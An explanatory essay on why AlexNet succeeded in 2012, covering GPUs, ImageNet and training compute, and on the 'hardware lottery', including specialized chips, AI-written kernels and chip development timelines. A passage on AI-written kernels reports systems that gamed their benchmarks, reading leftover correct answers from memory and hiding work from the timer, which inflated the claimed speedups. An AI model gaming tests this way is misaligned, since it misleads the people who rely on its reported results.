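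Making networks fast with CUDA still required someone to write efficient convolution kernels by hand, which was slow and error-prone. Krizhevsky was unusually good at this, according to Hsu, and had already written such a program for a much smaller set of images. The team also made the code public, so other researchers could build on it immediately, which fits Donoho's account.

### Each ingredient without the others

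Contestants in 2010 and 2011 had ImageNet's photographs but did not enter deep networks. Their programs fed hand-designed features to a support vector machine or a similar classifier. The best entry of 2010 had a top-5 error of 28.2%. The runner-up of 2012 used the same approach and had an error of 26.2% on slightly different test images. The other leading groups that year followed with 26.9% to 29.5%, according to a 2015 lecture by Hinton, *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*. Two years of work by strong groups on the same photographs had reduced the error by only about 2 percentage points, so computer vision probably lacked more than data.

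Other researchers had fast neural networks without ImageNet. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier, Masci and colleagues, 2011), from Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland, describes networks trained with plain backpropagation that reduced the error on MNIST's handwritten digits to 0.48% after 17 passes through the training data. The group's GPU-trained convolutional network, DanNet, won four image-recognition contests before AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012. DanNet used tanh and no dropout, so a deep network could beat its rivals without AlexNet's newest components, at least on small problems.

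Hsu says that DanNet's victories failed to sway the field because the datasets were small. On MNIST's 10,000 test images, the difference between an error rate of 0.8% and one of 0.4% is only 40 digits, which a skeptic could easily dismiss. Most vision researchers also thought that learning from examples alone would never work on natural photographs. Around this time, the leading computer-vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

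ImageNet gave a large network enough examples to learn from. It was also a hard enough test that a win on it impressed people who had ignored earlier wins by neural networks. AlexNet's success alone does not show how much each of these contributed to the breakthrough.

*How to learn an object recognition system with millions of parameters*, which came from Hinton's group before AlexNet, described two networks with about 100 million parameters each, more than AlexNet would have. They trained in a few days on a GPU, using far fewer than a million labeled images. They matched the best results of the time but did not lead the field to adopt deep learning. They worked on small images and used a different training method, so this is not a controlled comparison with AlexNet, but it does show that a GPU could already handle that many parameters.

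The core of the method was much older, as Hooker's dates show, and by the mid-1990s LeCun's convolutional networks were reading checks for banks. Understanding AI finds few design differences between those networks and AlexNet but a large difference in size, from 60,000 parameters in LeCun's 1998 network to 60 million in AlexNet. This comparison gives little attention to AlexNet's newer parts. Vinod Nair and Hinton had reported good results with ReLUs in 2010, and Hinton's group described dropout in a preprint in July 2012, a few months before the contest.

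Neither ReLUs nor dropout required a new chip. Kunihiko Fukushima used the ReLU function in a vision network in 1969. But both techniques are most useful in large networks that train for a long time, and few people had such networks in 1995.

Speech recognition changed at about the same time, without ImageNet. In the lecture course *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky compare deep networks with Gaussian mixture models, the older statistical method for matching sounds to parts of words. Microsoft's researchers trained both on 309 hours of recorded telephone calls. The deep network got 18.5% of words wrong and the older method 27.4%. When trained on 2,000 hours of recordings, the older method got 18.6% wrong.

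Nobody ran this kind of mixed comparison of method and data for AlexNet. In this speech recognition task, changing the method helped about as much as using six and a half times as much data. At Google, a deep network trained on 5,870 hours of speech had a 12.3% error rate, while the older method had a 16.0% error rate with far more data. Speech researchers already had enough recordings for the new method to outperform the old one. These results do not fit the claim that deep learning as a whole needed Li's photographs to succeed, although they might still fit the claim that it needed GPUs.

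### How long the run would have taken on other machines

A rough calculation can put numbers on the hardware. Each GTX 580 has 512 arithmetic units, which can each do two operations per cycle at 1.544 billion cycles per second. That gives a peak of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP per second. Real programs reach only part of the peak, and 30% is a reasonable assumption for a well-written one. Over five and a half days, or 475,200 seconds, two cards do

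2 × 1.58 × 10¹² × 475,200 × 0.3 ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

Counting the network's operations gives a similar answer. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) puts one pass of one image through AlexNet at 1.42 billion FLOP. Working out the derivatives costs about twice as much again, so 90 passes through 1.2 million images take

3 × 1.42 × 10⁹ × 90 × 1.2 × 10⁶ ≈ 4.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

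The contest slides by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) list 630 million connections, each requiring one multiplication and one addition. That brings the total to 4.1 × 10¹⁷ operations, so the 30% assumption looks about right.

A good desktop processor of 2012 had four cores running at 3.4 billion cycles per second, with up to 16 operations per core per cycle. A 2.4-gigahertz Pentium 4, a common processor in 2002, could do about four operations per cycle. If both also reached 30% of their peak, the same run would have taken much longer:

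| Machine | Peak FLOP per second | One training run | Runs in a year, one after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two GTX 580 cards | 3.16 trillion | 5.5 days | 66 |
| Desktop processor, 2012 | 218 billion | 80 days | 4 |
| Desktop processor, 2002 | 9.6 billion | 5 years | 0 |

A pair of GTX 580 cards was only about 15 times faster at training than a CPU running a carefully written program that used the whole processor. Understanding AI says that the GTX 580 made training hundreds of times faster than on a CPU, which is true if the CPU runs a simple program that uses one core and handles one number at a time.

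Fifteen office computers in 2012 could therefore have done the same arithmetic, if someone had found a way to keep them all busy and synchronized. In 2002, Japan's Earth Simulator, then the fastest computer in the world, had a peak of about 41 trillion FLOP per second and could have finished the calculation in around ten hours. But climate scientists were using it, and no one would have given two students time on it to test an unfashionable idea. By 2012 the students could buy the hardware they needed for roughly $1,000.

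The number of runs in a year probably mattered more than the length of any one run. Hsu says Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting the network and retraining it. With 80-day runs, he could have tried four versions of the full network in that time. ReLUs also made more runs possible. If tanh had slowed AlexNet as much as it slowed the smaller test network, each run would have taken about a month even on the graphics cards.

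The 2002 machine was also short of memory. Training has to store the parameters, their derivatives and a running average of recent derivatives. At four bytes per number, these take up 720 megabytes before any images are loaded, and many home computers of the time had 256 megabytes.

### Whether later ideas could have brought it forward

AlexNet's method was far from the most efficient one possible. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, trained a series of later image networks and stopped counting when each matched AlexNet's accuracy. They calculated the compute used as

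FLOP per image × images per pass × number of passes

By 2019, training a network to AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less computation than in 2012. Over the same period, chips improving at the original Moore's law rate would have become 11 times more efficient. EfficientNet-b0, the most efficient of the networks, needed half as many FLOP per image as AlexNet and 4 passes through the training data instead of 90, so most of the reduction came from learning more from each pass.

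A 44-fold saving would cut the 2012 desktop's run in the table above from 80 days to less than two, and the 2002 desktop's run from five years to about six weeks. On paper, later ideas could therefore have made graphics cards unnecessary in 2012 and the calculation practical in 2002. The photographs would still have been necessary, since all these networks trained on the same 1.2 million labeled images.

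The 44-fold efficiency gain is a rough estimate. AlexNet had reached almost its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also found that a smoother schedule for reducing the step size often improved the later networks' efficiency two- to fourfold. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* objects that the result is sensitive to the benchmark and the accuracy threshold. Hernandez and Brown tried a higher threshold, however, and found nearly the same rate of improvement, with the compute needed halving every 17 months instead of every 16. They think 44 is more likely too low than too high, because it leaves out any compute AlexNet saved over earlier methods.

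It is harder to say whether anyone could have found these ideas in 2002. Hernandez and Brown credit much of the gain to batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's outputs across a group of training images, and to residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output. Both take a few lines of algebra, and either could have appeared in a 1995 paper. But researchers developed them while working on large networks that were hard to train, and used ImageNet to test what helped. EfficientNet came partly from an automated search through many candidate designs, and the 44-fold figure leaves out the compute used in that search. Without EfficientNet, the gain is still 25-fold.

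Andrej Karpathy reran LeCun's 1989 digit network with modern methods and reduced its error rate by 60%, according to *Algorithmic progress in language models*. This suggests that some later ideas would have helped even at a very small scale.

### Hinton's lists

Hinton has explained several times why neural networks disappointed people for so long, and his explanation has changed. In *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings*, a talk he gave before AlexNet's success, he blamed a shortage of labeled data and the difficulty of adjusting the parameters well. He thought a new method, unsupervised pre-training, would solve both problems. The network would first learn the structure of unlabeled images, one layer at a time, and only then train on labels. AlexNet's makers did not use pre-training, though they still expected it to help. By 2015 Hinton was telling audiences that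 it was useful mainly when labels were scarce.

A later lecture in the *Neural Networks for Machine Learning* course, by Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, asks why backpropagation failed in the 1990s. Computers were thousands of times too slow, it answers, labeled datasets were hundreds of times too small, and deep networks were too small and badly initialized, meaning that their random starting values were poorly chosen. Hinton's 2015 lecture gives four reasons for the failure in 1986:

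1. Labeled datasets were thousands of times too small.
2. Computers were millions of times too slow.
3. Researchers initialized the parameters "in a stupid way."
4. They used the wrong nonlinearity.

The factor for computers is about right. A good workstation in 1986 performed less than a million FLOP per second, so two GTX 580s were at least three million times as fast. Specialized machines were also too slow. One of the builders of the Connection Machine, a parallel computer from 1985, recalls in an interview with Web of Stories that people ran neural networks on it, but that it was still thousands of times too slow.

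Half of Hinton's 2015 list consists of ideas, but he doesn't quantify their effects. Measured in compute, the wrong nonlinearity looks minor, since tanh required about six times as much compute, while computers were too slow by a factor of millions. The effect of initialization is harder to express in compute, because a deep network with badly chosen starting values may learn nothing, however long it runs. Similarly, Hernandez and Brown could not get one of the later networks to learn after they removed batch normalization, and they suspected that it would have needed very careful initialization.

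In their 2017 epilogue, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton call Li's dataset, ImageNet, "the essential missing ingredient." This is plausible for computer vision, since DanNet already had the GPUs and most of the method but changed few minds. But ImageNet came out in 2009, before the GTX 580 in late 2010 and dropout in the summer of 2012. Crediting the breakthrough to the most recent ingredient would mean crediting dropout, which required no new data or hardware and which DanNet had won its contests without.

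## How hardware and software decide which ideas look good

AlexNet's makers trained it on chips developed for video games. Hooker calls this a "hardware fluke" and thinks such accidents are common. In her account, researchers use machines that other people built for other purposes, and an idea that suits those machines gets good results early, attracts followers and comes to look like the better idea.

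### Two lotteries

Hooker's main example is the long neglect of neural networks. For several decades, general-purpose processors improved so fast and predictably that a specialized chip was a poor investment, since general-purpose chips would soon overtake it. A general-purpose processor fetches numbers from memory through a single channel. Hooker argues that researchers could not train networks with many layers until they tried graphics cards, because matrix multiplication quickly used up this channel's capacity.

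Software can also affect which ideas look good. LISP and Prolog were the favored programming languages of AI until the mid-1990s, and students usually had to master at least one of them. Both make it easy to write the logical rules that symbolic AI needed, but cumbersome to write a neural network. According to Hooker, neural-network researchers had no clearly suitable language until MATLAB in 1992, and lacked a good supply of software until libraries such as Lush and Torch appeared in 2002. She thinks symbolic AI stayed popular partly because it fitted the existing tools well.

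Software probably did affect which ideas looked good, but researchers also built software to suit the ideas they wanted to pursue. John McCarthy designed LISP in 1958 because he wanted to write symbolic AI programs. MATLAB had been on sale since 1984, and Hooker's source for her later date is the manual for its neural-network toolbox. Some researchers wrote their own tools in the meantime. *Software for ANN training on a Ring Array Processor*, by Kohn, Bilmes and colleagues, describes a C++ library from 1991 that let users build a network by connecting ready-made layers, much as people do today.

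### Machines built for neural networks

Engineers built specialized AI computers in the 1980s and 1990s. Hooker says that most of those that went into operation favored logic programming, and she names the Connection Machine, Space, the Ring Array Processor and Japan's fifth-generation computer project. She is right about the Japanese project, which centered on logic programming, and about Space, whose name stands for Symbolic Processing in Associative Computing Elements. Refenes's survey from the period also gives some support to the general pattern. It found that symbolic AI had, until then, influenced the design of parallel computers the most.

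The Connection Machine is a mixed case because it was proposed for symbolic AI but also ran neural networks. Hillis (1981), in *The Connection Machine*, proposed it for searching semantic networks, which store facts as labeled links between concepts. Zhang, Mckenna and colleagues, who worked for the company that made the machine, ran a neural network on a later model at about 180 million connections per second (*An Efficient Implementation of the Back-propagation Algorithm on the Connection Machine CM-2*).

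Hooker is wrong about the Ring Array Processor, which was built for neural networks. The paper she cites, *The Ring Array Processor (RAP)* (Morgan, Beck and colleagues, 1992), is subtitled "A multiprocessing peripheral for connectionist applications," and "connectionist" was a common word for neural networks. Two years earlier, *RAP* (Morgan, Beck and colleagues, 1990) gave the machine's specific purpose as training networks to recognize continuous speech. Each board had four processors with a combined peak of 128 million FLOP per second, and each processor worked on its own part of a matrix and passed results to the next around a ring. Kohn and colleagues used the machine daily for experiments that would have taken a workstation more than a century.

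The same Berkeley group then designed its own chip. *SPERT-II*, by Wawrzynek, Asanovic and colleagues, explains that a multiplier's area on the chip grows with the square of the number of bits it handles. Training by backpropagation works about as well with 16-bit parameters as with the usual 32-bit ones, so the group could fit eight small multipliers on one chip. The system trained a large speech network 19 times as fast as a mid-range workstation and 4.6 times as fast as a high-end one from IBM. The group built more than 50 of these systems and distributed them to other researchers.

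Wawrzynek and colleagues also provide good evidence for Hooker's point about memory. The mid-range workstation updated 7.0 million connections per second on a small network but only 4.2 million on a large one. The small network's 42,000 parameters fitted into the workstation's one megabyte of fast memory, but the large network's 1.6 million did not, so the processor had to keep fetching them from slower main memory.

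Other groups had machines that ran neural networks well. At Carnegie Mellon, a parallel computer called Warp routinely trained networks for a project on robots that recognize roads, according to *Neural network simulation at Warp speed* (1988). Witbrock and Zagha (1989) ran backpropagation on IBM's experimental GF11 at 900 million connections per second. Companies also sold neural-network chips, and *Neurocomputing hardware* describes three of them, including one from Intel.

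All these machines were far too slow for a network like AlexNet. Training takes about six operations per connection for each example. At the speeds their builders measured, AlexNet's 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP would have taken years, even with enough memory to hold the network:

| Machine | Connections trained per second | Time for AlexNet's calculation |
|---|---|---|
| IBM RS/6000-590 workstation | 17 million | 138 years |
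| SPERT-II | 79 million | 30 years |
| Ring Array Processor, up to 40 processors | 106 million | 22 years |
| GF11, with 356 of its 566 processors working | 900 million | 2.6 years |
| Two GTX 580 cards, 2012 | 158 billion | 5.5 days |

Hardware therefore held neural networks back in the early 1990s, but mostly because there was too little computing power. Researchers could build or buy suitable machines, but these were perhaps five or twenty times faster when they needed to be thousands of times faster. The speed advantage was also brief. If workstations doubled in speed every 18 months, IBM's would have caught up with SPERT-II in a little over three years.

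### The network that recognized cats

In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network on unlabeled images from YouTube, and one of the network's neurons came to respond to cats. Hooker writes that another group solved the same task a year later with two cores and four GPUs.

That group used more hardware than Hooker says. In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) trained networks with a billion parameters, about as many as Google's, on three servers in a couple of days. According to The Register (2013), each server had two quad-core processors and four GTX 680 graphics cards. Three servers would have had 24 cores and 12 cards in total, so Hooker's figure looks like a garbled description of a single server.

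The difference is still very large after the correction, but better chips explain only part of it. Twelve GTX 680 cards had a combined peak of about 37 trillion FLOP per second. If each of Google's 16,000 cores did eight operations per cycle at 2.5 billion cycles per second, their combined peak was 320 trillion. The smaller cluster did a similar job with about a ninth of that peak. It probably spent less time on communication, since Google had spread its neural network over 1,000 machines, while Coates and colleagues linked a few GPU servers with Infiniband, a fast connection.

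### Why chips favor some operations

A chip has to move numbers between its memory and its arithmetic units, and some calculations need far more movement than others. Arithmetic intensity is the number of calculations performed per byte moved. Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson described its effect on speed in 2009 with what they called the roofline model:

attainable speed = min(peak speed, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

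Nvidia's B200, one of the chips AI companies use for training today, can perform up to about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit matrix multiplication and move about 8 × 10¹² bytes per second to or from memory. To reach its peak speed, a calculation must therefore perform at least about 281 FLOP for each byte it moves.

Multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices takes 2 × 4096³ FLOP, or about 137 billion. The chip has to read two matrices and write a third, with two bytes per number:

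(2 × 4096³) / (3 × 4096² × 2) = 4096 / 3 ≈ 1,365 FLOP per byte

This is well above 281, so the multiplication can run at the chip's peak speed and takes about 61 microseconds. Adding the same two matrices, number by number, moves just as many bytes but takes one FLOP for each six bytes:

1/6 ≈ 0.17 FLOP per byte

8 × 10¹² × 0.17 ≈ 1.3 × 10¹² FLOP per second

The addition therefore runs at about 0.06% of peak and takes 12.6 microseconds. The multiplication does 8,192 times as much arithmetic in about five times as long. A new method made of many small additions will be slow, even if it needs much less arithmetic than competing methods.

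This complicates Hooker's explanation of why ordinary processors were bad for neural networks. A large matrix multiplication reuses each number thousands of times, so memory limits it less than almost any other operation. But the Berkeley group updated its parameters after every single example. Multiplying a matrix by one example uses each parameter once per pass, which gives about one FLOP per byte at 16 bits. Training on batches raises this ratio because the chip can fetch each parameter once and use it for the whole batch.

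Newer chips also reach their peak speed on a narrower range of calculations. Each of AlexNet's GTX 580 cards could move 192 billion bytes per second, and a calculation needed only 8 FLOP per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. The same calculation would reach only 3% of a B200's peak. Anything other than a matrix multiplication has to run on the B200's general arithmetic units, which can do roughly 80 trillion 32-bit operations per second, about 1/28 of its peak for matrix multiplication.

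### Capsules, sparse networks and state-space models

Hooker's main recent example is the capsule network, which Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2017. Where an ordinary neuron outputs one number, a capsule outputs several, which are meant to describe an object's position and orientation as well as whether it is present. Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google tried to make such a network run fast and reported their difficulties in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019). In the version they studied, each multiplication of two numbers in a convolutional layer becomes a multiplication of two 4 × 4 matrices.

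By the calculation above, a separate 4 × 4 multiplication has an intensity of about 1.3 FLOP per byte. A custom kernel could keep the small matrices on the chip and reuse them, but the standard libraries did not have one. Programmers had to build the operation from functions meant for other purposes, and rearranging data in memory between those functions took time. Hooker writes that performance is reasonable on CPUs but "falls off a cliff" on GPUs and TPUs.

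Capsule networks may well have failed for reasons that a faster kernel would not fix. Matthias Mitterreiter and colleagues argue in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023) that the networks don't learn the hierarchy of parts and wholes that motivated them. They also found that many capsules stop receiving a useful training signal and become inactive.

Sparse networks have a stronger case. Researchers can often prune a trained network, setting half or more of its parameters to zero, with little loss of accuracy. If the zeros can fall anywhere, the sparsity is unstructured. Skipping the zeros should save a lot of arithmetic, but it requires storing the positions of the remaining numbers. If each remaining 16-bit number is stored with a 16-bit position, a matrix that is half zeros takes up as much memory as a full one. Matrix units also handle the irregular pattern poorly. In *Sparse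 GPU Kernels for Deep Learning* (2020), Trevor Gale and colleagues wrote kernels that ran faster than ordinary 32-bit multiplication on an Nvidia V100 once about 71% of the numbers were zero. The comparison did not use the V100's matrix units.

In 2020 Nvidia released a chip that can double its peak speed if exactly two of every four neighboring parameters are zero. This rule allows 6 patterns for each group of four, compared with 16 if the zeros can fall anywhere. In *SparseGPT* (2023), Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh pruned a 175-billion-parameter language model by setting half its parameters to zero, with and without this restriction. The model predicted text less accurately with the pattern that the chip speeds up than with zeros anywhere. Its perplexity, which is lower when predictions are better, was 8.35 before pruning, 8.21 with zeros anywhere and 8.74 with Nvidia's pattern.

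State-space models show researchers changing an idea to fit the chip. Like other recurrent networks, these models carry a running summary, called the state, through a sequence:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜhₜ

Here x is the input, h is the state and y is the output, while A controls how much of the old state carries over. In *Mamba* (2023), Albert Gu and Tri Dao made A, B and C depend on the input, so the model could keep some inputs in its state and discard others. This ruled out the fast method that earlier state-space models had used. They wrote a kernel that kept the state in the chip's fastest memory and combined the steps in parallel, but the kernel could not use the matrix units.

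Dao and Gu's Mamba-2 (2024) restricts the state-transition matrix A to a single number multiplied by the identity matrix, so every part of the state within one unit of the model fades at the same rate. This makes the model somewhat less flexible, but it lets the chip process a sequence in blocks, mostly by matrix multiplication. The core of the model ran two to eight times as fast as the original Mamba's, which made a much larger state practical.

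Mamba-3 (2026) addresses the remaining bottleneck, text generation. To generate each word, a model has to read and write its whole state while doing only a few calculations per byte, so most of the chip's arithmetic units sit idle. One version of Mamba-3 uses these idle units by turning the state update into a small matrix multiplication, which does up to four times as much arithmetic in about the same time. At 1.5 billion parameters, this change raised average accuracy by 1.2 percentage points.

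These results are better evidence for the hardware lottery than the history of the 1990s is, because the chip stayed the same and how good the method looked depended on how well it fitted the chip. They also show that a poor fit can be fixed if somebody is willing to redesign the method and write the kernels.

### Moving software between chips

A researcher might avoid the problem by switching to a different chip, but only if the same program runs on it. In *The Grand Illusion* (2023), Fraser Mince and colleagues, including Hooker, tested this by running commonly used functions from three software frameworks, PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, on GPUs and TPUs. On TPUs, 44% of the PyTorch functions failed partly or completely. Of the PyTorch functions that could be timed on both chips, 81% were more than ten times slower on the TPU. JAX, which Google developed with TPUs in mind, had very few failures.

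These measurements are three years old, and developers have since fixed many of the gaps. The study also tested functions one at a time, which can exaggerate the slowdown on a TPU because the TPU's compiler gains speed by combining operations. But the pattern matches Hooker's theory. A researcher whose method used a function that failed in 2023 would have had to write a replacement or give up on the chip, whatever the method's merits.

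### Objections and replies

Hooker distinguishes ideas that suit the hardware from ideas that are superior. One objection is that no idea is superior independently of hardware, because a method that costs ten times as much for the same accuracy is worse for whoever pays, and its cost depends on the machine that runs it.

The contrast does make sense if it covers possible machines as well as existing ones. Let C(m, h) be the cost of reaching a certain performance with method m on hardware h. Method A has won a hardware lottery against method B if

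C(A, today's chips) < C(B, today's chips)

while

min over h of C(A, h) > min over h of C(B, h)

Suppose that a hypothetical method A costs $1 million to run on a GPU and $800,000 on a chip designed for it, while method B costs $5 million on a GPU and $400,000 on its own chip. A is the sensible choice today, but B would be cheaper to run if somebody built its chip. Developing that chip can cost tens of millions of dollars, so B's advantage matters only if enough people would use B.

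Nobody can measure how well most ideas would perform on ideal hardware, because nobody builds the ideal chip for a method that failed to catch on. New kernels provide a partial test, since they change how well a method runs without changing the method. In 2019, Barham and Isard complained that existing systems ran capsule networks poorly. Years later, capsule networks still lack convincing results on large images, which makes hardware a less convincing explanation for their failure than it was then.

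Another objection is that deep learning won fairly. A blog post for SIGARCH, a professional society for computer architects, sets out this view before arguing against it. The computer scientist Rich Sutton has long argued that the methods that make the best use of growing compute win in the end, and neural networks have done this best. If everyone now uses similar chips, new ideas compete on roughly equal terms, and better chips help everyone at once.

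Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind reply in their post that equal access to one kind of chip gives no advantage to an idea that needs another kind. Researchers already convert problems into matrix multiplications wherever they can, because this lets them use decades of optimized software. Nobody has shown that every part of intelligence converts well. This is a fair point, but it only shows that a better alternative might exist. Yazdanbakhsh (2025), in *Beyond Moore's Law*, also credits the lottery with speeding up progress by concentrating effort on approaches that existing hardware can handle.

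Chip designers also respond to algorithms that already work. Google designed its TPU for neural networks it was already using, and Nvidia added matrix units to its chips in 2017, five years after AlexNet. Algorithms also shaped low-precision arithmetic. Google's 16-bit number format, bfloat16, was developed together with machine-learning software. In the 1990s, the Berkeley group used its Ring Array Processor to find out how much precision a network needed before designing the next chip. On this evidence, successful algorithms influence hardware design at least as often as hardware determines which algorithms succeed.

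Hooker points out that a chip makes economic sense only if people will use it for more than three years, so designers choose operations that have already succeeded commercially. SIGARCH describes the resulting loop, in which algorithms that suit existing chips become dominant and companies then build still more specialized chips for them. An idea with no commercial users can enter this loop only if it runs tolerably on chips made for something else, as neural networks did on graphics cards.

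### Kernels written by AI

The software problem is cheaper to fix than the hardware problem. Barham and Isard had difficulty largely because a good kernel takes an expert days or weeks to write, and few researchers will spend that long on an idea that may not work. AI systems could write such a kernel for a few dollars or a few hundred.

Language models did poorly in the first careful measurements. *KernelBench* (2025), by Anne Ouyang and colleagues at Stanford, tested whether they could write faster kernels for 250 PyTorch programs while keeping the same outputs. The best models matched PyTorch's speed in fewer than 20% of cases. *CUDA Agent* (2026) reported that a model trained specifically for this work beat PyTorch's automatic optimizer on every task in KernelBench's two easier groups and on 92% of the hardest group. The developers ran these tests themselves, on a benchmark that people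 had been optimizing for a year.

Which kernels AI writes well matters more for the hardware lottery than its average score. In the 2025 post *Surprisingly Fast AI-Generated Kernels We Didn't Mean to Publish (Yet)*, Ouyang, Azalia Mirhoseini and Percy Liang reported kernels that a model had found by proposing and testing many variations. Its 32-bit kernel for layer normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs, ran almost five times as fast as PyTorch's. But its 16-bit matrix multiplication kernel reached only 52% of PyTorch's speed, and its 16-bit kernel for attention, the operation a transformer uses to compare words, reached 9%. Nvidia's engineers have spent years on the 16-bit operations that large language models use most. AI gained most on operations that human experts had worked on less, and most unusual ideas depend on such operations.

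In a more direct example, *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) used an open language model to write kernels for an unusual operation from AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures. The best kernel ran up to twice as fast as the best human entry in a public contest and cost a few hundred dollars to produce. It combined many small elementwise operations so that the chip moved less data, and passed the heavy multiplication to an existing 16-bit library.

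Several reported speedups have turned out to be wrong. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an "AI CUDA Engineer" that it said made programs 10 to 100 times faster. Outside users soon found that one kernel with a claimed 150-fold speedup was about three times slower than the original. The system had exploited a flaw in the test that let a kernel pick up the correct answer left in memory by an earlier run. Sakana admitted the mistake. *CUDA-L1* (2025) first reported an average speedup of 17.7 times and later lowered it to 3.1, with a median of 1.4. During training, its model had learned to move work onto a separate queue that the timer did not measure.

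These failures are avoidable, since anyone can rerun a kernel on new inputs with a better timer. A kernel for a new method is harder to check, because a small numerical error may look like a flaw in the idea. A researcher would need to keep a slow, simple version for comparison and train at least a small network with each version.

Better kernels also cannot exceed the roofline limit. A kernel can raise a method's arithmetic intensity by combining steps and keeping data on the chip, as the AlphaFold kernel did. But a method that must fetch six bytes for every addition can reach only 0.06% of a B200's peak, however well its kernel is written.

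## How long new chips take to design, make and deploy

If a method still runs badly with the best possible kernels, it needs a different chip. Hooker wrote in 2020 that a new chip typically takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, figures she took from a 2019 article. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) also gives two to three years for designing, making and deploying an accelerator. The most ambitious chips now cost much more. Reuters reported in *OpenAI set to finalize first custom chip design this year* (2025) that a single version of a chip for a large program could cost $500 million, and that software and supporting hardware could double that cost.

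### From an idea to a working chip

Architects first decide which operations the chip should do well and how much memory it needs. They write a program that simulates the planned chip and run typical jobs on it. Logic designers then describe the circuits in a language such as Verilog, and verification engineers check that the description does what the architects intended. The engineers cannot test every possible input. A circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and checking them all at a billion pairs per second would take 585 years. Engineers therefore prove some parts correct mathematically and test the rest on selected and random inputs.

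Layout turns the description into positions for billions of transistors and the wires between them. Tape-out is the moment when the designers send the finished layout to the factory. The factory needs a set of masks, patterned plates that it uses to print each layer of the circuit onto a silicon wafer. A set costs a million dollars or two for an older process and tens of millions for the newest ones. (A process is a generation of manufacturing technology, with a name such as 28-nanometer or 3-nanometer.) An advanced chip has roughly 80 patterned layers, and printing, etching and cleaning take about a day and a half for each:

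80 × 1.5 days = 120 days

The factory can work on thousands of wafers at once, but it cannot start a layer before it has finished the one below.

Packaging joins the accelerator to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a shared, densely wired base. Engineers then test the first chips and finish the software. If they find a serious fault in the circuit, they have to correct it, buy new masks and wait for new wafers. This happens often. In the Wilson Research Group's 2024 survey for Siemens, only 14% of chip projects succeeded with their first silicon.

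Installation can also cause delays. Google could not use a TPU v3 supercomputer until all 1,024 chips and their cables were in place, so one late component held up the whole machine. Since TPU v4, optical switches have let Google use each rack of 64 chips as soon as it is ready.

Companies rarely publish the time or cost of each stage, so the figures below are rough estimates for a chip on an existing process. The highest costs are scaled to match Reuters's totals.

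| Stage | Short case, months | Long case, months | Cost, $ millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 2 | 6 | 2–20 |
| Logic design and verification | 5 | 12 | 12–250 |
| Layout and tape-out | 2 | 6 | 6–130 |
| Masks and wafer processing | 4 | 6 | 15–50 |
| Packaging and testing | 1 | 3 | 3–20 |
| Correcting a fault and remaking the chip | 0 | 6 | 0–50 |
| Debugging and remaining software | 2 | 5 | 7–400 |
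| Installation | 1 | 4 | Depends on the number of chips |
| Total | 17 | 48 | 45–920 |

The short case assumes a team that knows exactly what it wants to build and makes no serious mistakes. The first chip for a new paradigm would probably take longer, because nobody would be sure yet which operations it needed, and most of the software would have to be new.

### Google's first TPU, OpenAI's Jalapeño and Taalas's HC1

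Google's first TPU took even less time than the short case, going from design through verification and manufacture to deployment in 15 months, according to Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*. Google's engineers had discussed special chips since 2006 but decided against them because the few programs that could use them could run almost for free on spare computers. They changed their minds in 2013, when they calculated that Google would need twice as many data centers if people used voice search for three minutes a day.

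The team saved time by limiting the design. The chip ran trained networks but could not train them, and it plugged into Google's existing servers. Its designers left out support for sparse networks to meet the schedule, so the new chip did not help a method that was already poorly suited to GPUs. They also gave it fairly slow memory. Jouppi and colleagues estimate that the memory used in a GPU of the time would have tripled the speed the chip achieved in practice. The team was also lucky. Google Cloud quotes the project's technical lead as saying that Google shipped the first silicon with no bug fixes or mask changes.

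In June 2026, OpenAI announced Jalapeño, a chip for running trained large language models. OpenAI (2026) says that it and the chip company Broadcom went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believes is the fastest development of any advanced chip of this kind. Engineering samples were running in the laboratory by June, and OpenAI plans to deploy the first chips by the end of 2026.

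The nine months cover only part of the work. By October 2025 the two companies had spent 18 months on chip designs for OpenAI, according to McKay's *OpenAI and Broadcom to co-design custom AI chips*. That work began around April 2024, so deployment at the end of 2026 would come about 32 months later. Some of the early work may have gone into plans that OpenAI dropped, but a newcomer to chip design would have to go through that stage too. Large-scale use will take longer. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Broadcom to co-develop 10GW of custom AI chips* gives the end of 2029 as the target for installing all 10 gigawatts of the planned hardware.

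Taalas, a Toronto startup, has gone furthest in specialization. Its first chip, HC1, runs only one language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, whose parameters are built into the circuit. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, chief executive Ljubisa Bajic says the company can turn a model it has not worked with before into hardware in two months. It reportedly does this by having most of the chip made in advance and changing only two layers of wiring for each model.

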